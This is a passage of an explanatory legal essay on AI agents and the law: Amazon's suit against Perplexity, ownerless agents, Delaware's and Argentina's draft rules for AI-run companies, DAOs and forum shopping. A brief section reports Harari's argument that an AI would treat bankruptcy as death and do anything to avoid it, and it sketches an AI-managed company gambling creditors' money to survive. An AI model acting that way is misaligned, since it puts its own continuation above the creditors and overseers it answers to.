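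Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the federal Act required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

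In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The order never took effect because the appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

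On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order altogether. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that the customer was the one doing so. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. They ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noting that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

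Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case continues, and no order against Perplexity is in force.

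Under contract law, too, responsibility may fall on the users. Amazon now blocks Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a popup that refers to conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon will probably have to show that Perplexity also accepted those conditions or induced customers to break them. Suing customers individually would make little sense, because each lawsuit would cost far more than a typical order is worth. But Amazon can close their accounts, and it blocked Muse without going to court.

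The maker remains the better target in practice. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives its instructions from them. An order binding Perplexity could therefore stop every copy at once. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, because at some undefined point the provider becomes the one who acts. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no such provider.

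### An agent with nobody behind it

What if the scale business's two disputes involved an ownerless agent that had no user and didn't work through a company?

In the dispute over the $30,000 deposit, the agent would be the claimant. The American statutes and the Model Law can attribute an agent's acts only to a person. If someone launched the agent and still uses it, that person can come forward, prove the connection and sue, but then the agent is no longer ownerless. If there is no such person, the supplier probably never had a contract with anyone. A buyer whose contract is void can normally demand the money back, but only a legal person can make that claim. The supplier can therefore keep the $30,000 until somebody shows a better right to it.

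To sue over the $40,000 invoice, the manufacturer needs a defendant. American courts often let a claimant begin a case against an unnamed person, then order hosting companies or payment firms to disclose who the customer is. If the disclosure identifies the person who launched the agent, she cannot escape responsibility under Article 7 merely by showing that its purchases surprised her. She might argue that she had stopped using the agent months before, and the article does not specify how long "use" lasts.

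If the search finds nobody, the manufacturer may still recover its goods. A registered security interest in the scales would let it seize them wherever they are. Without one, it could argue that there was no contract and that it therefore still owns them. Courts can sometimes also act against property without a personal defendant, as when a creditor sues a ship under maritime law. All of these options require property within a court's reach. Scales in a warehouse are easy to seize, but the agent may have sold them before anyone looks.

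Those sales raise the question of who owns the agent's earnings. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes answering it with old property doctrines. If someone can trace the agent to an owner, Fagan applies accession, the rule by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Under accession, an agent that another agent created without being told to would belong to the owner of the agent that made it, whereas the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns such an agent.

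Fagan argues that ownership of an untraceable agent should depend on where the software runs. If it runs on a physical server that one person or company uses exclusively, that person or company should own the agent. If it runs in a large provider's cloud, the agent should go to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. This follows the rule of first possession, which traditionally decides who owns a wild animal. Where an agent isn't worth the trouble of capturing, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

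Fagan worries mainly about tax. An ownerless agent that prepares tax returns would pay no tax on its own income, so it could undercut every competitor that pays tax. People would then have a reason to deliberately cut ties to an agent while still using its services. The rule of first possession makes this risky, because a stranger could lawfully take over the agent.

The rule is less helpful to creditors. If the agent holds $25,000 and owes the manufacturer $40,000, nobody will want to take it over along with its debts. If the new owner gets it free of debts, the manufacturer loses the full $40,000. A sensible compromise would be to pay creditors first from whatever the agent holds and give the finder a share as a reward, but a court would have to supervise the capture. The rule could also reward theft, because outsiders can't easily tell an agent with no owner from one whose owner is discreet.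 An agent whose code nobody manages to decrypt would stay ownerless, and its creditors would go unpaid.

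## Should the law let an AI agent run a company of its own?

An AI-run company is a legal entity with an AI agent managing its daily business. Such a company would solve several of the ownerless agent's problems. It could sue for the $30,000 deposit and own the money from selling the scales, and the manufacturer could sue it for the $40,000. Lawyers disagree about whether current American law requires a human to be involved in such a company, and officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted new rules for AI-run companies.

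### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law may already let software control a company that has no human owners. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, normally risk only the money they put in. A person forms an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, which requires the company to follow the decisions of a particular program. The person then withdraws, and the company continues without members.

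The main obstacle is a rule in the model LLC statute that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule because it is not on the statute's list of rules that such agreements cannot change. For states with stricter laws, he suggested two LLCs that own each other. The software would not be a legal person, but it would control one, which is nearly as good for most business purposes.

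The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to read the statute this way, since its drafters never meant to create companies without owners. No court seems to have decided the question. In 2023, Nay made a claim in the journal *Science* similar to the one Scherer disputed, arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company alone (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

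A memberless LLC would be easier to sue than an ownerless agent, because it has a name, an address for legal papers and its own property. But creditors could collect only from what it owns, and no human owner would lose anything if it failed. A judge might not know that no human was involved, since some states, including Delaware, do not require an LLC to name its members in its public filing.

### A group that never registered

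Some people run businesses through code without registering a legal entity. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued one such group, the Ooki DAO. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is run through smart contracts and the votes of people who hold its tokens. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that move assets automatically when set conditions are met.

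The software let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, first ran it through an ordinary company that had not registered with the CFTC. In August 2021 they handed control to the DAO, after telling its supporters that nobody would then be able to comply with regulators' orders. The CFTC settled with the founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

The CFTC served the lawsuit through a help-chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Crypto industry groups objected that a DAO is a technology, not something anyone can sue. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to serve identifiable token holders as well, and it served the two founders. He then held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association under California law. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and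 told it to take down its website.

The case shows that a group can't avoid a lawsuit merely by not registering, though the judgment gave the CFTC no control over the smart contracts. The case would help much less against an ownerless agent, because Californian law defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons joined for a common purpose, and such an agent doesn't fit that definition.

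Token holders also risked personal liability. In a separate case in 2023, people who had lost money in a hack of the same software sued the DAO and several people connected with it. A federal judge in San Diego let them argue that the DAO's token holders were general partners, each liable for all of the group's debts. This risk gives people a strong reason to want a registered legal form with limited liability.

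### Delaware's draft

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies, and its officials have the most detailed plan for such a form. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and test it in a supervised programme. The draft, dated 2 June 2026, has no sponsor or bill number. Spotlight Delaware reports that a state committee on AI proposed it and that legislators expect to consider it in 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax.

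An AIC has exactly one member, which can be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The test programme admits only Delaware entities as members, so a person who wants to take part must first set up an ordinary company to serve as the member. That company names a human representative, but nothing in the draft makes the representative liable for the AIC's debts.

The manager has to be an AI agent. It runs the business, keeps a signed record of everything it does, and is legally the company's agent, a status DeMott thinks software cannot have. If the AIC loses its manager, the member has to run the business and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

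In return for limited liability, the member would have to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, though Delaware sets none for an ordinary LLC. The AIC would have to hold at least that much in cash or short-term securities, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts plus the minimum. If the minimum were $50,000 and the AIC owed its manufacturer $40,000, it would need more than $90,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or short-term securities. It could not pay out profits that took it below that level. If losses took it below that level, the member would have to add money, and a creditor could enforce that duty.

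The member does not otherwise owe the AIC's debts. A creditor cannot hold the member liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allows business that it should have known was outside the purpose stated in the public filing. "Wilful" here includes conduct that the person should have known was illegal.

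Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would shield its owners as intended. The capital rule is one reason for doubt. If an AIC lost a lawsuit and owed $2 million that it did not have, the rule seems to require the member to add money until the AIC's assets exceed its debts again, which would amount to unlimited liability. But another clause frees the member from liability for those debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to reconcile the two.

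Before any deal, the AIC must give its counterparty the member's name and contact details, its registration number, the date the test ends and a place to complain. It must also disclose the liability shield and that the state does not endorse it. During the test it may deal only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, the draft would let the kitchen-scale business sell to shops but not to the public.

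If both sides go ahead after these disclosures, they accept the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, as the only forum for disputes about the deal. The AIC also needs a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to accept legal papers. If a claimant, such as a manufacturer with an unpaid invoice, cannot serve that agent, the Secretary of State accepts the papers instead. The member also submits to Delaware's courts and remains bound after selling the company.

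The draft also addresses the problem in Quoine v B2C2, where the judges had to look for a programmer's knowledge. It presumes that an AIC knows any information its agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. An AIC that bought $30 scales for 12 cents each would have to show that it did not know about the mistake. The presumption of knowledge is probably too wide, because a capable model could work out many things that it never considered.

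Nay and Delaware Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the draft lets only the member sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. An AIC that fails to pay its $1,000 annual tax cannot pursue any claim in Delaware's courts until it pays, although others can still sue it and its contracts remain valid. It would then have no court for disputes over its test deals, because only the Court of Chancery can hear them.

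Officials can end a test quickly. The programme's administrator can suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe the participant is breaking the law, is about to do so, or is harming the state's interests. The participant can appeal to the programme's committee but not to a court. It must also swear in advance that it can switch the agent off. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital, and a dissolved AIC pays its creditors before its member. Each test may last up to 24 months and the programme up to 30, and the Act expires 36 months after it becomes law.

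### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law, which, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* notes, does not provide for a company without people. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, the bill would let companies do business through AI agents without any employees if they put the word "Automated" in their names. It would also let founders create a form of DAO that is a registered company, with specific rules for its use of smart contracts and blockchain.

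Milei has promoted the "non-human corporation", in which human shareholders are optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. But even the bill's most autonomous form, the DAO, needs several humans. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) lists a representative to sign for the company and a promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It also needs a compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. The DAO's administrators must be human, and a public register records their names. Only people who have proved their identity can hold its tokens, and removing this check from the code is a ground for dissolving the company.

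The manufacturer with the $40,000 invoice would often be unable to recover the money from these humans. The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered, and most trade debts arise later. After registration, the manufacturer can normally claim only against the company's own assets, unless an administrator broke the law or abused their powers.

Marval mentions no special capital requirement for automated companies. According to its summary, single-member companies could own other single-member companies, whereas an AIC cannot own another AIC. The bill would also stop public registries from adding their own conditions, so officials who distrusted an automated company would have less discretion to refuse it.

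The bill has moved slowly. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the meeting ended without a committee recommendation.

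The debate resumed in August, and the committee was still hearing experts on the 19th, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). One lawyer asked the Senate to reject the bill, and two provincial officials warned that it could intrude on the provinces' powers. A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but includes "human responsibility" in its title.

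### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes using companies partly to tell AI agents apart. Agents can copy themselves, merge, or run on several models at once, so a court may struggle to identify which one cheated the manufacturer. The article distinguishes thin identity, which ties each action to a human principal so that a creditor has someone to sue, from thick identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals. The law needs thick identity where principals cannot fully control their agents, because it then has to influence the agents directly.

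The article's "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, has human owners, but AI systems run it. It can own property, make contracts and sue. The human owners provide thin identity, and competition is supposed to produce thick identity. Suppose one AI system controls an A-corp with $200,000. If it shares control with a system that has different goals, the newcomer may spend the money on its own goals, so the first system has good reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. A-corps that share control carelessly will tend to lose their money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent that a fine can deter.

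This depends on AI systems having lasting goals, which some may not have, and being unable to easily keep resources elsewhere. Copies of one model might also run a thousand A-corps with the same goal, in which case confiscating $200,000 from one would have very little effect on the systems that run the rest.

### States that forbid AI personhood

Other American states have tried to settle the matter by denying AI legal personhood. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same list from its general definition of "person" in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather. Legislators were probably thinking at least partly of campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals.

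These laws probably do little about AI-run companies. They deny personhood to software, but an LLC is already a legal person, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Bayern's argument is therefore about as strong in Idaho as it was before the state passed its law.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as officers, directors or managers of companies, and it would hold humans and ordinary organisations responsible for the harm AI systems cause. An AI agent could still run a company in practice if a human manager approved everything it suggested, but a court would at least have a person to question.

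### Assets or someone to punish?

Milei makes a strong argument for AI-run companies in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argues that if these companies are riskier than others, people who deal with them have a greater need for identifiable assets to claim against. A state can dissolve a company, hold it liable and attach its assets (seize them for a creditor). Milei considers a claim against a company's net worth better than no protection.

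That comparison fits an ownerless agent but not one with a principal, because the manufacturer can usually sue the principal and collect from everything that person owns. But if the principal moves the agent into a company with $10,000, the manufacturer can collect only that amount.

Principals can already do this with an ordinary LLC, so a new form should be judged partly by what it adds to the LLC. Delaware's capital and disclosure rules would leave the manufacturer better off than an LLC does. But a principal who dislikes those rules can keep the LLC and appoint a human manager who does whatever the agent suggests.

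Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that unless the United States creates a careful legal framework for AI-run companies, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. That may be true of some businesses, but people who want to hide are the least likely to apply for a two-year supervised test.

According to The Next Web, Harari objects that company law depends on a human who clearly answers for the company's decisions, and that removing that human leaves a gap. He recalled that the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had used as a comparison, burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei replied that the Dutch state had given that company an army and the right to make treaties, which ordinary companies do not have.

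Suleyman also opposes the plan and has written that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This is a good objection to giving software its own rights, but it has less force against an AIC or an A-corp, where the company is the legal person and humans own it.

The disagreement about punishment matters more for courts' leverage. Harari argued that an AI system cannot go to prison, and that it would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. Milei sees a contradiction, since an AI system with so much to lose should be more careful than a human executive.

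Both could be right, depending on how much money the company has. A company with $500,000 and few debts has good reason to be careful. But if it has only $50,000 and must pay a manufacturer's $60,000 invoice next month, it could bet the $50,000 on a venture that has a 20% chance of returning $150,000 and otherwise returns nothing. The bet returns only $30,000 on average, but it is the company's one chance of survival. If the company takes it, the manufacturer's expected payment falls from $50,000 to $12,000.

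Human owners of failing companies face the same temptation, but a human director who gambles away creditors' money risks disqualification or even prosecution, which an AI manager does not. Delaware's capital rule partly makes up for this, because an AIC breaks the rule before its debts exceed its assets, so a creditor can go to court while there is still money left.

### A hundred small companies

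PYMNTS reports that Milei also calls limited liability a precondition for AI systems that use independent judgment in unpredictable settings. But limited liability moves part of the risk to other people rather than removing it. A manufacturer can refuse credit or charge more for it, but a stranger whom an agent harms had no chance to bargain.

Capital requirements are meant to protect such people, but Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners can easily get around these requirements. He writes in his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many companies that each hold very little.

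Suppose an owner has 100 agents, the law requires $10,000 of capital for each, and one agent causes $500,000 of harm.

| How the owner organises the agents | Capital in each company | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 company with 100 agents | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 20 companies with 5 agents each | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 companies with 1 agent each | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The owner puts in $1 million in each case, but splitting the business greatly reduces both what the victim can collect and the owner's reason to be careful. If each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of causing such an accident, preventing it is worth about $500 per agent per year to the owner of the single company, $50 to the owner of the 20 medium-sized companies, and $10 to the owner of the 100 companies. The drop to $50 fits Zucca's finding that companies of only a few units keep most of the liability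 shield.

The Delaware draft would make splitting more expensive, because its minimum applies to each company regardless of size. At $50,000 each, 100 companies would tie up $5 million. But the owner could earn interest on most of that money, and a victim might still collect only $50,000. The programme's committee could refuse to approve 100 companies, although it would be hard to keep reviewing each case if millions of agents needed approval.

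Zucca would add up liability across companies under common control, so that the victim could collect the full $500,000 however the owner divided the business. This would not be enough if all 100 agents ran on the same model and a single defect made each of them cause an accident in the same year, because the harm would be $50 million and the companies would have only $1 million of capital.

The developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small part of the harm under current rules. He compares it to a bank that sells packaged loans to investors and must keep at least 5% of the risk. An AI developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the agents' users cannot pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

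Stricter solvency rules would not solve this either. A standard used in insurance regulation requires a company to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure expected once in 500 years falls outside that standard, so the rule gives companies almost no incentive to prevent it.

### What each design does to the two powers

The designs differ in how they affect a court's power to refuse an agent's claims and its power to make the agent's side pay.

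| Design | Power to refuse | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members | Weaker in practice, because the court may not know that an agent is behind the claim | Stronger against an otherwise ownerless agent; weaker if a wealthy principal would have been liable |
| Unregistered group, as in Ooki DAO | Little change | Stronger if the group has human members; no help if it has none |
| Delaware's AIC | Stronger, because only the member can sue and unpaid tax closes the courts | Stronger against the company; probably weaker against its owner |
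| Argentina's automated company | Slightly weaker, because registries cannot add conditions | Stronger against the company; weaker against its founders after registration |
| A-corp | Stronger, because the AI systems that run it have access to courts that they could lose | Stronger if its owner cannot split the business among many A-corps |
| Ban on AI personhood | Complete against an agent suing in its own name, but then there is no access left to threaten | Unchanged if there is a principal; no help if there is none |

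A ban therefore works best for agents whose principals are easy to find, which describes most agents today. The A-corp and the AIC would be more useful if many agents had distant or careless principals, because a court could seize the company's own assets and a state could withdraw the company's access to the courts. Both would protect creditors much better if courts treated companies with the same owner as a single company.

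## Can an AI-run business choose a friendlier country, court or arbitrator?

An owner who dislikes Delaware's capital rule can register the company elsewhere. Its contracts can also name another country's law and courts, or send disputes to an arbitrator. This is forum shopping, which means choosing the country, court or arbitrator with the most favorable rules. The kitchen-scale business could register in the Marshall Islands, buy stock under English law and arbitrate in Singapore, while its suppliers, stock and customers are all in other countries. How much it gains depends on whether those other countries accept its choices, and they accept some much more readily than others.

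### Where the company registers

When a company from one country does business in another, most courts apply its home country's law to its internal affairs, meaning the relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Otherwise, a company that trades in thirty countries would face thirty sets of rules about who runs it. So if the Marshall Islands lets software manage a company, a judge in Kansas will normally accept the software's decisions as the company's own.

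Home law also affects outsiders. It usually decides whether an unpaid creditor can collect from a company's owners and how much anyone can learn about who they are, as the law professor Lynn LoPucki points out in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). The owner's choice of registry may therefore limit whom a manufacturer with an unpaid $40,000 invoice can claim against.

Some jurisdictions limit a business's ability to avoid their company law by registering elsewhere. California applies parts of its own company law to foreign companies that operate mainly in California. Several European countries follow the real seat doctrine, under which a business must register where its central administration is. If it registers elsewhere, courts may treat it as unregistered, and its owners can lose their limited liability.

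European Union law has weakened the doctrine. In the Centros case of 1999, a Danish couple had formed an English company, which needed almost no capital, and wanted to run it entirely from a Danish branch. Denmark refused to register the branch because the couple were avoiding its minimum capital rule, but the EU's Court of Justice held that it had to. In the Überseering case of 2002, German courts had refused to hear a Dutch company's claim over faulty building work because the company had moved its administration to Germany without registering there. The Court of Justice held that Germany had to let it sue. An EU country therefore can't turn away a company from another EU country merely because its owners chose a more lenient registry.

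Applying the doctrine to an AI-run company would be awkward anyway. The model might run on servers in Virginia while the owner lives in Lisbon and the warehouse is in Poland. A court would have to pick one of these places as the seat, and the company could move its computing overnight. LoPucki adds that such rules mostly concern shareholders' meetings and director elections, which hardly matter in a company that software controls.

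### Competition for registrations

LoPucki argues that AI-run companies are very hard to stop because governments earn fees from the companies they register. A company can register in one place and operate almost anywhere else, and the company law of the place where it registered still applies to it. Governments that want the fees therefore have a reason to regulate less, and LoPucki expects this competition to end with almost no regulation. A legislature that banned companies without human controllers would lose fees without stopping anyone, because the founders would register with another government instead.

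An existing company can also move abroad by selling its assets to a new company there, merging into one, or filing papers to convert itself into a foreign company. None of these requires moving its equipment. LoPucki checked the law in eight places outside the United States. Six of them, including the United Kingdom, Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, let companies both arrive and leave by at least one of these routes, while China and Japan allowed none. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company hold a second registration with them, so that it can move there if its home government becomes hostile.

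Many countries require a human director or representative. LoPucki thinks this rarely keeps software from running a company, because the company can hire someone who follows the software's instructions and replace anyone who doesn't. Among the countries he studied, he found serious obstacles to this workaround only in Switzerland and China.

Regulators may also be unable to tell which companies have human controllers. LoPucki cites an experiment in which J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada company and opened an account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using an uncertified scan of a driving licence that showed an old address.

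LoPucki fears that AI-run companies would do best in crime, where having no body to arrest is most useful. He thinks controlling them would take direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on software control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and real-time international tracing of money. He doubts governments will do all this in time.

Shawn Bayern, whose memberless LLC prompted the article, accepts part of this. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), he writes that if the courts of even one state accept his method, other states would almost certainly recognise the resulting companies. But he notes that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. Even without a repeal, such a company would face outside regulation and lawsuits, and the state could try to dissolve it. If its software could not hire a lawyer, the company would lose every lawsuit by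 default.

LoPucki's own account of foreign companies offers a stronger reply, because he accepts that a state can seize whatever assets and operations a company keeps within its borders and can set conditions for doing business there. He complains that states mostly choose not to impose their own company law on foreign companies. A legislature can change that choice, and re-registering elsewhere does not move a company's physical assets, such as warehouses, out of the state.

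LoPucki's forecast about disclosure was partly right. In 2018 he cited an estimate that a bill to reveal companies' owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, so the competition for fees did not prevent reform. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, which brought the result closer to his forecast.

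### What happened with DAOs

Several governments have competed to attract decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are companies run partly by code, so DAO laws are a rough test of the theory. The law firm Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* describes Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee as would-be "Delawares of DAOs". Utah passed a DAO law in 2023, and New Hampshire considered one. Nord's (2023) *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation* explains that both drew on a model law, written by a group of blockchain lawyers and technologists, that requires no minimum capital. In 2024 Utah banned AI personhood but kept its DAO law, which suggests that legislators saw no conflict between the two.

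The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people, also recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as limited liability companies in November 2022. Its finance minister said the country "commits its courts and its resources" to decentralisation, according to The Block's *DAOs recognized as limited liability companies by the Marshall Islands*. Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home* presents the law as a challenge to Wyoming.

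These laws are permissive in some ways. A Wyoming DAO must state how far algorithms will manage it, according to the Secretary of State's *DAOs FAQs*, but there is no upper limit. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets a smart contract manage the company and provides for registration within 30 days. A DAO there does not have to keep ordinary accounts or minutes if its decisions are on a public blockchain with explanations people can read.

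But both laws provide for dissolving a DAO that is no longer under the control of at least one natural person, a rule the Marshall Islands copied from Wyoming (*Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*). The Marshall Islands also requires the name, address and passport number of every member who holds 25% or more of the company. If no member holds that much, it requires the details of whoever actually controls the company.

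The Bahamas, the newest competitor, has the strictest rules. Its *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* requires a DAO to have a "responsible person", either a resident or a local company with a named human, who answers for the DAO's activities. The DAO must provide a yearly audit of its smart contracts unless the regulator exempts it, and it must promise not to register as a DAO anywhere else. If it loses its responsible person and doesn't appoint another within ten business days, the regulator can appoint one.

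This is only moderate evidence against LoPucki's prediction that competition leads to no regulation at all. A founder who dislikes the human-control rule can still form an ordinary LLC, and the Sharman experiments suggest that many company-formation agents would help set one up. The rule is also vague, since a hired nominee might count as being in control. In Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, the DAO itself has to declare that it is dissolving, which an AI agent with no human controller may not do.

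Few DAOs took up the early offers. Kramer Levin counted fewer than five registrations in Tennessee by July 2022, when nearly 5,000 known DAOs held $9.7 billion. Wyoming had more, but none of the best-known DAOs had registered there. In Fortune (2024), Miles Jennings, the general counsel of the investment firm a16z crypto, blamed federal law. A DAO's tokens might count as securities if they were shares in an LLC. The Corporate Transparency Act also required LLCs at the time to report their owners, which a DAO with hundreds of thousands of anonymous members can't do. Wyoming's own law could not remove either problem. The state tried again in 2024 with a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members.

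Even Wyoming forbids its officials to issue a certificate of authority to a foreign DAO (*Wyo. Stat. Ann. § 17-31-116*, 2026). A company from elsewhere normally needs that certificate before it can sue in a state's courts, so a DAO that chose the Marshall Islands for its easier rules may have given up some of its access to Wyoming's courts.

Delaware's approach fits LoPucki's theory better in that the state is asking its future customers to help write the rules, which is unusual for a regulator. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says Delaware "intends to set the norms for governing AI agents" and invites the companies building them to help develop its new legal form. However, the present draft is stricter than Delaware's law on ordinary LLCs.

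### What a contract can choose

Most trading countries let businesses choose which country's law governs a contract. In the European Union, a Polish buyer and an Italian seller can choose English law even if the deal has no connection with England. New York lets parties with no connection to the state choose its law for contracts worth at least $250,000, and its courts for those worth at least $1 million. Since a 1972 Supreme Court decision, American courts have generally enforced clauses that name a foreign court.

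Consumers usually keep the protection of their home law even if the contract names another country's law. Sanctions and competition rules apply regardless of the contract, and ownership of goods normally depends on the law of the place where they are located. The EU's rules on choice of law also don't cover the legal capacity of companies. A clause that names English law can settle questions such as when a delivery is late, but it can't give an ownerless agent the legal capacity to sue.

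Arbitration gives businesses the most freedom. They choose the arbitrator and the seat, the arbitration's legal home, whose courts can cancel the award. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts must respect a valid agreement to arbitrate, and must enforce awards made in other member countries unless one of a few exceptions applies.

### Why the friendliest court may be worth little

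A judgment from the Marshall Islands cannot reach a supplier's bank account in Vietnam until a court there recognises it.

In an invented example, the company has a 95% chance of winning back its $30,000 deposit in a friendly court and a 60% chance in the supplier's home court, but the home court recognises only one in five of the friendly court's judgments. Before costs, suing in the friendly court is worth 0.95 × 0.2 × $30,000 = $5,700, and suing in the home court is worth 0.6 × $30,000 = $18,000. A biased court is worth even less, because other courts notice the bias and recognise fewer of its judgments.

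For awards, Article V of the New York Convention limits the reasons for refusal. The losing side can try to prove one of these:

- A party to the arbitration agreement lacked legal capacity, or the agreement was invalid.
- The losing side did not get proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decides something the parties never sent to arbitration.
- The tribunal or its procedure did not match what the parties had agreed or, if they had agreed nothing, the law of the seat.
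- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate its public policy. It cannot refuse because it thinks the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong.

Incapacity is the obvious objection to an AI party. The Convention refers to the law "applicable to" each party without specifying how to find it, but for a company most courts apply the law of the place where it is registered. If that law allows software to run the company, the company would usually have capacity. An ownerless agent with no company would lack capacity, and the Convention might not apply to its disputes at all, because it covers only those between "persons, whether physical or legal".

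Public policy is less predictable. Courts read it narrowly, and an American appeals court held in 1974 that it covers only violations of a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". An order to refund a deposit is unlikely to violate them. A judge might decide differently if the case involves a company that no human owns or controls, especially if the national legislature has banned such companies.

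The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 serves a similar purpose for court judgments, but far fewer countries apply it, among them the EU's members and the United Kingdom. The United States signed it in 2022, but signing alone does not bind a country.

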